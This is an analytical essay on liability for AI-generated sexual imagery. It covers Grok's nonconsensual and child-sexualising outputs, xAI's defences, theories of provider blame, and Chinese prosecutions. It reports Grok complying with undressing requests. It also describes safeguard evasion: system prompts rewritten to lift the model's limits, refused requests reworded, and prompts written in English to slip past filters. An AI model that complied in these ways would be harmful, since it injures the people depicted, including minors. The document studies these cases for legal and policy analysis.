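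Reuters ran the most systematic retest, and the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* carried the results. Nine reporters gave the chatbot fully clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions, often saying that the person had not consented. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts (82 per cent) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67 per cent) in late January. With so few prompts, the drop could be chance. In 17 of the 45 mid-January cases, a reporter had told Grok that the picture would be used to degrade the person. The reporters did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, so the test covers milder images than most criminal laws do. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama declined every time when given the same or nearly the same prompts.

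On 15 January, 29 per cent of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X. Where X had removed a post, anyone with the image's direct URL could still view the image.

By April the public problem was much smaller. NBC News' *Musk's Grok AI chatbot is still making sexual deepfakes* found dozens of sexualised images and videos of real people that Grok or its users had posted to X over the previous month. None showed a naked woman or anyone who appeared to be a minor. Grok now refused or ignored many direct requests, so users had turned to indirect ones. After NBC News shared its findings, most of the posts disappeared. X said its safeguards included prompt filters, frequent model updates and real-time analysis of evasion attempts.

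### xAI's account, and its new owner

Later documents use different company names, though the chatbot is still called Grok. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI, and X with it, in February 2026. When Oregon sued over Grok's images in November, it named X Corp., SpaceX itself (under its full name, Space Exploration Technologies Corp.) and two companies called SpaceX Super Intelligence, one a corporation and the other an LLC. *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026) quotes a spokesperson for "SpaceXSI", and some news outlets write "SpaceXAI".

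Throughout its name changes, the company has held that responsibility lies mainly with users. Under its terms, users own what Grok generates and are responsible for it. At a Dutch court hearing in March, the company argued that it could not prevent all abuse and should not be penalised for what malicious users did. Moon (2026) reported in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* that the company sued a man in July, alleging that he had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children.

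The company stated this view most fully in November, in reply to the suits by Oregon and Virginia. It called sexual content involving minors "abhorrent" and said that neither such content nor explicit images of real people made without consent had any place on Grok. It said that people who had tried to make such material with Grok Imagine had done so by breaking its terms and "working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards", and that it had promptly tightened its protections when some of them succeeded earlier in the year. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*, contrasts the reply's serious tone with Musk's early jokes. New Mexico has since brought a similar suit, which also names Musk personally, according to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026). The claims in all three suits are still allegations.

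The statement does not fit what happened on the public account in January. It concerns explicit images and Imagine, and some users may well have worked hard to get those images. AI Forensics stressed that users of the public account "did not need to circumvent the system". Bouchaud recorded one thread in which strangers edited a picture that an apparently teenage girl had posted of herself. Grok complied with a plain request to put her in a bikini and another to put her in an explicitly sexual pose.

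Musk offered a narrower defence on 14 January, writing that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". CCDH's estimate of 23,338 images is consistent with this, because its definition included children in swimwear or underwear. However, the Internet Watch Foundation had reported "criminal imagery" that online users said they had made with Grok.

### How much the design explains

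Demand for these pictures predated Grok, since nudifier sites had existed for years, but Grok made the pictures free, quick and public. The rise in January cannot be attributed mainly to any one cause, because the editing feature, Musk's bikini picture and the example set by other users all arrived within about a week. Publicity from Musk, Grok's owner, may have contributed as much to the rise as any feature.

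The later fall is better evidence that xAI's choices affected the output. Within two weeks, the share of images showing people in minimal attire fell from about half to less than a tenth. Some of this may reflect a change in users, since non-subscribers had generated 78 per cent of the images before the payment limit and almost none afterwards. But the three rival chatbots refused the same kinds of request in the same month, so it was technically possible in January 2026 to block a one-line request to undress a stranger. xAI had released its feature without doing so reliably.

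The pictures spread and hurt so many people at once because Grok's replies were public, but that does not explain how explicit they were. AI Forensics also examined 2,000 private or semi-private conversations with Grok and found that most of the content showed nudity or sexual activity, making it far more explicit than the bikini pictures on X. The group does not present those conversations as a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate how common such content was across the app.

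Outsiders could sample Grok's output because Grok posted it publicly. They can't do the same for services that deliver pictures privately, so the lack of similar counts for other companies is no evidence that their models produce less. Genevieve Oh, an independent analyst, told NBC News that Grok probably outproduced all other nudifiers combined, but her research was still under way. Reuters tested three rivals on only one kind of request, so a clean result there doesn't show how they would handle other requests or how later versions would behave. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reported a comparison in which Gemini rejected one request but eventually generated a picture of a celebrity trapped in a giant's hand.

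## Who is to blame for an output that a user asked for?

xAI made its best case for blaming users in July, when it sued one of them. According to The Next Web's *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (2026), the complaint alleges that Terry Harwood opened accounts under false names, that Grok refused his requests, and that he kept rewording them until it turned ordinary photographs into sexual ones. Harwood had not publicly responded when the article appeared. In several other courts xAI is the defendant, and its opponents argue that the company must answer for what Grok generates.

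Both sides rely on ideas about blame that are much older than AI. People often explain those ideas by comparing the provider to something more familiar.

### Four pictures of the provider

When a man uses an image service to make a fake nude of a colleague, the provider shares the blame. He types a few words, and the model produces every detail of a body he has never seen. His request also runs on the provider's computers, where the provider could refuse it. A camera maker, by contrast, is responsible for defects but not for what its customers photograph. The same rule suits software in which a forger paints the body by hand, because the forger supplies both the idea and the skill. An open-weight model on the man's own computer is more like the camera, since its developer can no longer refuse his request, but the model still produces the image from a few words.

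A newspaper that prints a libel shares the blame with the writer, because an editor read the article and chose to run it. If an AI provider is a publisher, it is responsible for everything its model produces. Providers resemble publishers in that they write and enforce rules about content. But no editor looks at a generated picture before the user receives it, and no outside author submitted it. The picture may also reach nobody except the user. Defamation law would still count that as publishing, because telling one other person is enough, as Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023) explain in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*

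They use an invented man, Brian Lee, to show how much the wording of a request matters. If a user asks what crimes Lee has committed and the chatbot makes up a robbery, the chatbot has produced a false factual claim. If the user instead requests a story about Lee committing a robbery and then passes it off as true, the user has spread the falsehood. This reasoning doesn't apply to nudification, because a fake nude can humiliate the colleague even if everyone who sees it knows it's fake.

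A painter who accepted a commission for prohibited content would share the blame with the client, because the painter could have declined. This comparison comes closest to the real division of work, in which the user gives a short brief and the provider's system carries it out. It also matches how users feel. *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (2023) found that people don't see themselves as the author when a model writes text for them, although they often don't credit the AI in public. They felt more ownership when they had more control. But a painter understands and agrees to each commission, whereas a provider decides in advance, for millions of users at once, which kinds of request its system will fulfil, and nobody at the provider considers the individual request.

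The provider might instead be an accomplice, someone who helps with another person's wrong. The user is then the main wrongdoer, and the provider's blame depends on how much it helped, what it knew and whether it wanted the user to succeed. This describes a nudifier site better than a general image service, since the site's operator built it for one purpose and knows what customers come for. Unlike a getaway driver, who knows about a particular robbery, the provider of a general service knows only that some users will ask for forbidden pictures. Its role is also more direct than the driver's, because its system makes the picture.

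### The grounds of blame

The four comparisons disagree partly because they rest on different grounds for blaming someone. The simplest ground is causation. The picture wouldn't exist if the man hadn't asked for it or if the service had refused, so both caused it. Even when the man would have gone to another service, that doesn't excuse the provider, just as a thief isn't excused because somebody else would have taken the unlocked bicycle. The January surge on X, whatever its causes, also shows that the number of such pictures isn't fixed. But causation casts blame too widely, since even the company that supplied the man's electricity contributed to the picture.

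A test of control limits blame to those who could have changed the output. Guo and Wang (2026), in *Responsible Insiders*, argue that people who write system prompts and templates have special duties because they shape a model's output from the inside. Policymakers set rules beforehand and ethics committees review harm afterwards, but prompt engineers can intervene while the system is working. The argument applies at least as strongly to the company that employs them. The court in Yuyao reasoned similarly, saying that users chose only within a framework the defendants had built. If a developer has released its model's weights, any blame must rest on its decision to release them and the precautions it took first.

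A knowledge standard is harder to apply to a service with many users. In the earlier example of 10 million daily requests, the provider could know that about 500 prohibited ones would get through each day without knowing which 500. Such general knowledge is often enough for moral blame. A company that sells heaters knowing that one in 10,000 will catch fire can't excuse itself by saying it didn't know whose house would burn. US courts have often required more. Henderson and colleagues note that in copyright cases, courts have required knowledge of particular infringements, and a large risk of infringement somewhere on a site wasn't enough. This requirement can reward ignorance, because a company that studies and corrects its model's failures also creates evidence that it knew about them.

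Most large providers don't want their models to undress strangers. Foreseeing a result is different from aiming at it, but the law sometimes treats the two alike. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) cites an American tort rule under which a person who acts knowing that harm is substantially certain counts as having intended it. The rule goes too far for products that very many people use. A car maker can be certain that some of its cars will kill people, but hardly anyone would say it intends those deaths. Intention is therefore a poor reason to blame a general image service, though it is a good reason to blame the operator of a nudifier site.

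Profit alone is the weakest ground for blaming the provider, since the company that supplies its electricity also profits. It matters more in combination with the other grounds. A provider that charges for each picture has a reason to keep allowing a lucrative kind of request. A company that keeps the gains from a service also has a weak case for arguing that strangers should bear the harm the service causes.

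### Does the user's deliberate choice relieve the provider?

A user who knowingly asks for prohibited content acts freely and deliberately, and people tend to pick out such acts as the causes of an event. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, credit this observation to the legal theorists Hart and Honoré. American law has a related concept, the superseding cause, which is a later act so independent that it relieves the earlier actor of liability. Henderson and colleagues consider someone who finds an elaborate jailbreak, gives the model a script of harmful dialogue and connects it to social media to bully vulnerable people. They suggest that it makes more sense to hold such a person liable the more they modify the system. They add that a victim could still argue that the provider should have taken reasonable precautions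 against such manipulation.

The case for holding someone responsible despite another person's later, deliberate act is strongest when they should have guarded against exactly that act. A night watchman who leaves the door open can't defend himself by saying that the burglar chose to walk in. Similarly, undressing people is an obvious misuse of a service that edits photographs of them. A user who asks for this in one line is to blame, but the request doesn't excuse a provider that had no working check.

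Harwood's alleged conduct is a harder case. False names and repeated evasion make a user more blameworthy, and a refusal shows that the provider had taken some care. But rewording a refused request takes no expertise, and providers should expect it. xAI says in its complaint that it has suspended more than 52,000 accounts and sent more than 73,000 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Those figures are evidence of enforcement, but also evidence that such attempts are predictable.

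*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on negligence and autonomous AI agents, argues that it misplaces responsibility to excuse developers because the particular route to an injury was novel, complex or obscure. The argument also applies well to a provider that says nobody could have foreseen the exact wording of a new jailbreak, since the wording of jailbreaks keeps changing while the harm stays the same.

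### Does blame divide?

If two people push a car off a cliff together, each is fully to blame, and finding the second doesn't halve the guilt of the first. Carro and Lagnado have evidence that people judge deliberate misuse of AI in much this way. They told British and American participants about an AI system that hacked bank accounts and asked them to rate each party separately from 0 to 100. In one version, a malicious user ordered the hacking. The developer had discovered in testing that the system could suggest attacks on banks, but released it anyway to beat competitors. The 81 participants who judged this version gave these average ratings:

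| Party | Caused the harm | Is to blame | Could foresee it |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | 85.7 | 87.5 | 71.3 |
| Developer | 77.9 | 77.8 | 80.8 |
| AI system | 54.3 | 49.2 | 53.5 |

In an earlier experiment that left the developer out, a different group rated the malicious user's blame at about 87, so adding a culpable developer left the user's blame almost unchanged. The user's intention made a much larger difference. When the user asked only for money and the system chose hacking by itself, the user's blame fell to about 50 and the system's rose to about 74. The scenarios were invented bank thefts, and the developer in the table knew of the danger, so the ratings may not hold for sexual images or for a provider that had tested and protected its service carefully.

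Using AI doesn't seem to reduce a user's blame, even when the user causes harm through carelessness. *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, by Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, surveyed 1,802 people in the United States, Britain, China and Singapore about Robin, who produces a blog post, skims it and puts it online. Robin got 12 to 25 points less credit out of 100 for a helpful post produced with a standard chatbot than for one written by hand, in the three countries where the researchers could compare the two. When the post was full of harmful disinformation, using the chatbot did not significantly reduce the blame in any of those countries, and British participants blamed Robin 11 points more. Using a model trained on Robin's own writing generally restored the lost credit. The survey asked only about Robin, so it doesn't show that people excuse the company behind the chatbot.

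Damages have to be divided between the man and the provider because his colleague's loss is a fixed sum. Suppose a court values her loss at $100,000 and puts 80 per cent of the fault on the man and 20 per cent on the provider. Under proportionate liability, each pays only its own share, so if the man has no money, she gets $20,000. Under joint and several liability, she can collect the full $100,000 from the provider. Some US states use one rule, some use the other, and some use a compromise between them.

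Jurors may divide fault in a way that is worse for victims if they blame the AI itself, which can't pay anything. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave 199 American mock jurors cases of accidental harm, such as a scammer's use of a cloned voice to fake a kidnapping. Of the 190 whose answers passed a check in both of their cases, 69 (36 per cent) assigned some fault to the AI system. The researchers then told the jurors that the system was not a legal person and could bear no fault. In 73 per cent of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI, some of its share moved to the user or the victim instead of the company that deployed it. The figure is 27 per cent on a stricter measure, which allows for all the remaining shares growing in proportion.

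One juror divided the fault for a leaked manuscript into 10 per cent for the victim, 40 for the company, 35 for the user and 15 for the AI. Without the AI, the juror gave the victim 25 per cent, the company 30 and the user 45, so the company's share fell. The victims in these cases had all contributed to their loss, for instance by ignoring advice to back up data. Jurors would have less reason to shift blame to a woman who had only posted a portrait. Nguyen and colleagues suggest joint and several liability for those who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care, which would protect victims when blame shifts to a user who can't pay.

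It is less clear whether people blame a chatbot's owner less when the chatbot seems humanlike, as might have happened when Grok apologized in January. Epstein, Levine and colleagues found in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* that people who see AI as more humanlike allocate responsibility to it differently. Nguyen's team found at most a weak link between how humanlike people think AI is and how they allocate responsibility.

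### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

Economists who study law ask which rule would prevent the most harm at the least cost, regardless of who deserves the blame. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for placing the cost of an accident on whoever could avoid the accident most cheaply. *Who Moderates the Moderators?* applies this idea to online platforms and notes that the law sometimes holds intermediaries accountable for harm that others cause when the intermediaries can avoid it at the lowest cost.

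The man could have prevented the harm most easily, by not asking. The colleague was in the worst position to prevent it, since her main precaution would have been to keep her face off the internet. The threat of punishment or damages doesn't reliably stop users like him, because many are hard to identify and some are children or have no money. If it did, there would be little economic reason to burden the provider.

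Reinier Kraakman's 1986 article on gatekeepers describes them as private parties that can prevent misconduct by withholding their cooperation, as an accountant can by refusing to approve false accounts. Kraakman argued that the law should enlist gatekeepers when ordinary penalties don't deter the wrongdoers and the gatekeepers lack sufficient reasons of their own to act. They must also be able to stop the misconduct reliably and at a reasonable cost, whatever alternatives the wrongdoers have. A hosted image service can refuse a plain request to undress someone, but the user can then download an open-weight model. The refusal therefore prevents the harm only if the user gives up or fails elsewhere.

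A gatekeeper also needs to know how much precaution is enough. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, the American judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution (*B*) with the probability of harm (*P*) multiplied by the size of the loss (*L*). Under his test, omitting the precaution is negligent if *B* < *P* × *L*. Most safeguards lower a risk without removing it, so the comparison should use the reduction in *P* from each safeguard.

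The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a service handles 100 million edits a year, and 2,000 of them produce a sexual image of a real person without that person's consent. *P* is one in 50,000. If each image causes an average loss of $5,000, the expected harm is 10 cents per edit, or $10 million a year. The provider is considering a check on every edit, and then a second, stricter check in addition to the first.

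| | First check | Adding the stricter check |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited images prevented | 1,800 | 150 more |
| Harm avoided | $9 million | $0.75 million |
| Running cost | $1.5 million | $1 million |
| Cost of lawful edits blocked, at 50 cents each | $1.5 million (3 million edits) | $5 million (10 million edits) |
| Total burden | $3 million | $6 million |
| Does the formula require it? | Yes | No |

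The first check costs 3 cents per edit and prevents 9 cents of expected harm. The stricter one would be worth its cost only if the average loss exceeded $40,000 ($6 million divided by 150). Many people would value the harm of an abuse image of a child far above that, or refuse to put a price on it. That refusal points to a moral objection to the whole method, which weighs the colleague's dignity against other people's convenience and leaves her unprotected if protecting her costs too much. The formula is also difficult to apply in practice, because the provider holds most of the data needed to estimate *B* and *P*.

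The formula doesn't determine who should pay when a user can't. *Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2025) models a platform that connects users with firms, some of which are harmful. If the harmful firms can pay for all the harm they do, holding only them liable is enough. If they can't, the threat of damages deters them too little, a problem that Spier (2023) traces to 1986 work by the economist Steven Shavell. Making the platform liable for the residual harm, the part that the firms can't pay for, then gives it a reason to raise its prices and to spend more on detecting and blocking harmful firms.

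In the case of nudification, the man takes the place of the harmful firm. If the colleague loses $100,000 and he can pay only $5,000, the residual harm is $95,000. The model doesn't fit exactly, because its victims are customers of the platform and the colleague may never have used the service. If she hasn't, the provider doesn't risk losing her as a customer when it harms her, which strengthens the case for liability. *Foundations for Platform Liability* (2025) lists harm to people outside a platform's network among the factors that an up-to-date economic analysis should include, along with wrongdoers who can't pay, platforms that make money from engagement, and the growing feasibility of monitoring by AI. In Hua and Spier's model, the best level of liability depends on several conditions, including whether others can observe the platform's effort, so they don't conclude that more liability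 is always better.

### Liability without a machine that intends

Many legal rules depend on what somebody knew or meant, and both legal proposals here assume that a model has no intentions. Henderson and colleagues concluded that under US law this could leave nobody liable for some harmful AI speech. Liability for helping a criminal, for instance, usually requires knowledge or purpose. One court was willing to hold the publisher of a manual for contract killers liable, but that publisher had admitted that it meant to assist criminals. In 2023 the Supreme Court refused to hold social networks liable for a terrorist attack when the terrorist group had only used their ordinary features. Henderson and colleagues argue that these cases together would excuse AI companies in all but the most extreme circumstances.

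For defamation, they propose judging how a company designed its system. The company would be liable for false statements only if it hadn't used standard practices to reduce them, and following recognised best practices would give it a safe harbour. They reject strict liability, which applies regardless of fault, because it could shut down a promising industry.

Ayres and Balkin reach a similar position by comparing an AI program to an agent who works for somebody else. An employer can't escape responsibility by replacing an employee with software, and those who design, supply or use the software should have to keep its risks reasonably low. Where a rule requires intent, they would have the law presume that the program intended any reasonably foreseeable results. Each company's duties would depend on its role in the product. Designers would have to choose training data carefully, filter, test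 and update, and would be responsible for foreseeable misuse. A warning to users wouldn't excuse careless design. A person who prompts a model for defamatory material and publishes it could also be liable.

Both proposals deal largely with false statements, including ones a model invents that nobody wanted. Intent is easier to find in nudification, because the man who asks for the picture has the intention that the machine lacks. An objective standard, which ignores what a party actually thought, matters here mainly for the provider. Under that standard, the colleague could show that the provider was careless without proving that anyone there knew about her picture.

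"Standard practices" may be poor if the whole industry is careless, though this was less of a problem for plain requests to sexualise strangers in January 2026, when three of Grok's rivals were refusing them. Companies may also block lawful material to avoid being sued. The law often protects human speakers by asking what they actually knew, so that fear of liability doesn't silence them. Ayres and Balkin answer that a program has no such fear, and that the public's interest in receiving its output doesn't justify the same protection. But the people who set the filters do fear lawsuits, and when they block too much, users lose access to lawful pictures.

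Kaminski, in *The Developing Law of AI*, cautions that risk regulation "comes with baggage". One drawback in the worked example is that a provider that took every reasonable precaution would still leave 200 people a year with no claim for negligence. Ayres and Balkin would presume intention wherever a rule requires it. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, instead propose factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular rule, without making the system a legal person. This could keep rules that require intention in use, but a court would still have to decide which person or company should answer for the intention attributed to the system.

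Ayres and Balkin would hold those who design and run AI systems to a standard of reasonableness, even where the law requires recklessness, knowledge or purpose from a person acting without AI. That would make it easier for the colleague to recover damages. In a criminal trial, it could send a provider's staff to prison for carelessness when the same offence, committed without AI, would require proof that they knew or intended what they were doing.

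## When does a provider commit a crime through its users' prompts?

In 2026, two Chinese cases ended in prison terms for people whose paying customers had typed the prompts. The defendants in both cases had rewritten system prompts to get past a model's built-in limits, and the courts relied heavily on this in convicting them. A provider that leaves its safeguards in place but tolerates their failures is harder to convict. Prosecutors must show that it knowingly helped its users, or find an offence that covers neglect or the tool itself.

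### Alien Chat

Alien Chat was a companion app whose users paid to talk with AI characters. Two developers, whom the press calls by the pseudonyms Wang and Li, began building it in May 2023 and put it in app stores the next month. They marketed it to young people as a source of intimacy and emotional support. They had no model of their own, so they connected the app to a foreign one. In April 2024, after users reported the app to the authorities, police arrested both developers and the service shut down.

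By then Alien Chat had 116,000 registered users, 24,000 of them paying, and had collected 3.63 million yuan (about $520,000) in fees, as Cao (2026) reported in *AI software under lens for facilitating porn talk*. Police examiners read 12,495 chats from 150 randomly chosen paying users and classed 3,618 of the chats, or 29 per cent, as obscene. Those chats came from 141 of the 150 users, according to the Yangtse Evening Post. The sample excluded people who had never paid, roughly four-fifths of registered users.

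The trial court in Shanghai's Xuhui district inferred the developers' intent from their system prompts. Zhang (2026) reports in *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial* that one phrase allowed explicit sexual content and another told the model it could be "unconstrained by morality, ethics, or law". The court also found that the model would not have kept producing obscene text if the developers hadn't repeatedly modified those prompts. It concluded that they made the changes to help sexual conversations run more smoothly, not to improve the app's performance.

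The developers reviewed only the background descriptions of characters, not what users typed or what the model answered. They also had not carried out a security assessment or registered the service, both of which China's interim rules on generative AI required. Their defence pointed out that the app was already running when the government issued those rules in July 2023. The court replied that the two developers were industry insiders who knew about the rules and still did nothing.

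The court used the same rules, which give the provider of a generative service the responsibilities of a content producer, to decide who had made the obscene text. It also reasoned that Wang and Li had played the decisive part by steering the model towards obscenity. The second reason carries more weight in a criminal trial, because an administrative rule can assign a producer's duties to every provider, even one that tries hard to prevent obscene output. Such a rule can't by itself show that somebody committed the crime of making obscene material.

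### Making or disseminating?

Police, prosecutors and judges disagreed about which crime Wang's case involved. *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判，罪名微调、刑期不变* (The Beijing News 新京报, 2026) lists the offences they named at each stage.

| Stage | Offence |
|---|---|
| Police open the case | Illegally using an information network |
| Police detain Wang | Making obscene material for profit |
| Prosecutors approve the arrest | Making and disseminating obscene material for profit; illegally using an information network |
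| Police hand over the file | Making obscene material for profit; illegally using an information network |
| Prosecutors bring the charge | Disseminating obscene material for profit |
| Trial court convicts, September 2025 | Making obscene material for profit |
| Appeal court gives final judgment, 3 December 2026 | Making and disseminating obscene material for profit |

The network offence, which was dropped before trial, concerns websites and online information that serve unlawful ends. Chen and Xiong (陈 and 熊, 2018), in *利用信息网络犯罪行为二元形态的教义解读*, explain that it partly punishes preparation for a crime as a crime in its own right. It would have let prosecutors focus on how the developers set up the app, whereas the other two offences require them to explain what happened when a user and the model exchanged messages.

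"Disseminating" suggests passing material to other people, but in a one-to-one chat only the user who prompted the text reads it. The trial court acknowledged that the chats lacked the features of dissemination, and convicted the developers of making obscene material instead. Convicting them of making the material avoids the question of an audience but raises one about authorship, because a model generated the obscene replies in answer to messages that the developers never saw.

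The appeal court's judgment contains both labels, making and disseminating, and leaves the sentences at four years for one developer and 18 months for the other. Listing both acts did not require longer sentences, because Chinese criminal law treats making and disseminating obscene material for profit as alternative forms of one offence, with one scale of penalties. But the dissemination label could matter a great deal to other providers. If a service disseminates text whenever it replies to the user who asked for it, every hosted chatbot disseminates everything it generates, even in private chats.

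The verdict can also be read more narrowly. Alien Chat ranked its most popular characters and rewarded the people who wrote them, which the trial court saw as a way of drawing more users into the chats. The appeal judges may have counted this promotion as the dissemination, in which case their reasoning would not apply to an app without such features. The Beijing News learned of the verdict from a defendant's family, and the Yangtse Evening Post from a defence lawyer. Neither reported the court's reasons for the change, so it is too early to say which reading is right.

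Two Chinese legal experts had argued in January that the privacy of the chats should not protect the developers. Xu Hao, a Beijing lawyer, told Cao that the model and the platform were open to the public even if each conversation looked private, and that unreviewed content could harm users, especially minors. Zhu Wei, of the China University of Political Science and Law, said that private sexual talk stops being a private matter when an uncontrolled, profit-driven platform amplifies it. Both arguments are good reasons to regulate such an app but weaker reasons to classify a message to one willing adult as dissemination, because they concern the size of the service and would apply whatever the offence was called.

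### Objections to the conviction

Wang's lawyer, Zhou Xiaoyang, denied that his client had intended to build a pornographic chatbot. He said Wang had edited the prompt to make the model more intelligent and better at meeting users' emotional needs, according to the South China Morning Post's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (2026). But Zhou also disclosed that the prompt included an instruction for the model to expect graphic violence and explicit sexual content. A developer aiming mainly at companionship might include that instruction so that the model would not break off an adult love story, but it is much harder to argue that the developer did not foresee sexual replies.

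The defence was stronger on causation. Zhou said that the foreign models available at the time tended to give pornographic replies anyway, and that technical experts had testified in support of this. He asked the appeal court to hear specialists and order experiments on whether identical prompts would necessarily produce pornographic content. The court adjourned on 14 January 2026 to consider expert evidence and held a second hearing on 21 May.

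Requiring that a system prompt "necessarily" produce obscene replies sets the standard too high, since a prompt can make them far more common without guaranteeing one in every chat. A more useful experiment would be to send the same user messages to the same model twice, once with the developers' system prompt and once with a neutral one. With the developers' prompts, 29 per cent of the sampled chats were obscene. If the neutral prompt gave 25 per cent, the foreign model and the users would explain most of the problem, whereas a result of 2 per cent would mean that the developers' wording explained most of it. The police sample can't separate these explanations, because every chat in it came from the app as the developers had set it up.

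Yan Erpeng, a law professor at Hainan University, objected to treating the developers as creators. He argued that they had supplied a tool and had at most helped users to generate pornography, and he doubted that the state should punish the helpers when it had not charged the users. A helper is normally guilty only if someone else commits an offence, so if an adult commits no crime by having a sexual conversation with a chatbot, the developer has not assisted one. The courts avoided this problem by holding that the developers were themselves makers of the pornography.

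Another analyst, who asked the South China Morning Post not to name her, defended the conviction, arguing that the developers had designed the model to generate explicit content for users, which disrupted public order. Her argument applies even if no user is guilty, but it depends on the finding about design, which Zhou disputed.

Zhou also thought the authorities should have started with a warning or an order to fix the app. He said the law demanded a lot of a start-up that hadn't developed the underlying model. That complaint is fair when a small company overlooks a weakness in somebody else's model, but it is much weaker once a court has found that the company wrote the instructions that removed the model's limits.

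### Yuyao and the control test

The six defendants in Yuyao could less easily deny their purpose. Zheng, a former AI programmer at a large Chinese games company, came across a foreign pornographic chatbot in July 2024 and decided to build something similar for money. His team launched its service on a foreign platform in January 2025. Customers paid to exchange sexual messages with a character, then spent points on pictures. The service produced more than 370,000 stills and over 6,000 moving images. Examiners classed more than 5,000 of the moving images as obscene. The service took in only $24,000, or about 170,000 yuan. The court imposed fines and prison terms ranging from three years and one month to three years and ten months.

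The judge in the case, Zhu Zhanglin, explained the reasoning to Legal Daily (法治日报). In criminal law, "making" obscene material means expressing particular ideas or feelings in it through conception, design or arrangement. People used to do this by hand. The judge argued that the definition must now cover material that a model generates, and that the defendants did the designing when they turned a general-purpose model into a specialised tool for producing pornography.

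The court rejected the defence that users had made the choices. It reasoned that the defendants had built the framework for those choices and kept "substantive control" over what the model could produce, and therefore found a direct causal link between their conduct and the pictures. The judge added that people who have changed a tool cannot defend themselves by citing technological neutrality, the idea that misuse of a tool does not make the tool itself wrongful.

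A commentary in the Beijing Youth Daily, *“越狱”AI大模型造黄，研发人员获刑冤不冤？* (2026), called the users' choices the defendants' best argument but still agreed with the court. The court's answer is persuasive for a service whose owners built it to produce pornography, but control alone is far too broad a test. Every provider builds the framework within which its users choose, including a careful provider whose filters fail one time in 1,000. Zheng's team differs from such a provider because it broke the model's limits on purpose. Under the rule the judge stated, a provider makes obscene material if it uses technical means to break through a model's ethical and safety limits and so produces such material. The rule doesn't cover a provider that merely fails to strengthen weak limits.

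Users can also be makers. In October 2026, a court in Jinhua convicted seven people who had used various AI programs to draw obscene pictures of Chinese cartoon characters and then sold them in chat groups for comics fans. The offence covered making, copying, selling and disseminating. China Newsweek (中国新闻周刊) reported in *确认了：系淫秽物品！陈某（00后）等7人获刑* (2026) that they had sold more than 130,000 pictures for over 160,000 yuan. The main defendant, Chen, let fans vote on which character to "transform" and wrote his prompts in English to get past the software's checks.

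The two groups earned similar sums, but all seven Jinhua sellers received suspended sentences of eight months to two years, while the Yuyao six went to prison. The Jinhua court judged each seller on their own sales, so the 160,000 yuan was spread over seven separate businesses. It also gave the sellers credit for confessing, repaying the money and having no criminal record. The difference in sentences therefore doesn't show that Chinese courts consider providers worse than users.

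### Counting pictures that cost almost nothing to make

Chinese courts grade these crimes partly by quantity, and the Yuyao judge was uneasy about applying this older approach to AI. In Alien Chat, the trial court noted that the amount of obscene material, the number of members and the illegal income all far exceeded the thresholds for a crime. Such thresholds are a poor guide when a customer can create another picture with one click. Zheng's service earned less than half a yuan for each still it generated, which would be too little to keep a human illustrator working.

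The judge therefore called on courts to discount numbers that are high only because the technology is fast. They should consider how far the material spread or might spread and what harm it did, and distinguish mass generation from generation on demand, and public distribution from closed use. On this approach, a person who produces 100,000 pictures and posts them deserves a heavier sentence than one whose service produces the same number for customers who keep them.

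The two distinctions can conflict. Alien Chat generated text on demand and in private, so both would favour a lighter sentence. In January 2026 Grok also worked on demand, but it posted its pictures in public threads where the person depicted and her acquaintances could see them. Private use is also a weak excuse for some content. A secret image of a child's abuse is still illegal to possess in many countries, and the colleague in the photograph has lost control of her likeness even if only one man sees the result. The judge was discussing pornography in general, where privacy reduces the harm more.

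### A provider that leaves the safeguards in place

Suppose a company leaves the model's limits in place. It knows that some users get prohibited pictures out of its service, but decides that better filters would cost too much. The control test in Yuyao would not settle whether the company is guilty, because the company has not broken through those limits.

Chinese law has a separate offence for network providers that neglect their security duties. It dates from 2015 and carries up to three years in prison. A provider commits it when it breaches a legal duty and refuses a regulator's order to correct the breach, and serious consequences follow, such as the large-scale spread of illegal information. Zhou wanted a similar sequence for Alien Chat, with a warning first and prosecution only for those who ignore it. A provider that tolerated prohibited content can escape punishment for this offence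 by obeying the order. The offence also raises the difficulty about private chats again, because the law has to treat replies to individual users as information that "spreads".

Another Chinese offence punishes people who knowingly give technical support to someone else's online crime. It fits a service whose users make material to sell, as the Jinhua group did. The offence applies badly to Alien Chat because, as Yan noted, the authorities did not accuse the app's customers of anything.

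German law starts from the opposite position when the material is CSAM. The user who generates a realistic abuse image commits the main offence, so the provider could be guilty of aiding it. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues examined when that would be the case. Two public prosecutors and two legal scholars worked separately through a basic scenario and a series of variations, then discussed their differences until they agreed.

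Everything depends on intent, because German law doesn't punish anyone for making CSAM, or helping to make it, through carelessness. But intent includes "conditional" intent, where a person sees that a crime is possible and accepts it. A developer who wrongly trusts that the filters will hold has been careless at most. One who expects some abuse images to get through, and has decided to live with that, may be a criminal. From outside the company the two can look the same, so prosecutors would have to infer the developer's state of mind from facts such as these:

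| Fact | Effect on the case for aiding |
|---|---|
| Up-to-date moderation that brings the risk down to a tolerable level | Aiding is unlikely |
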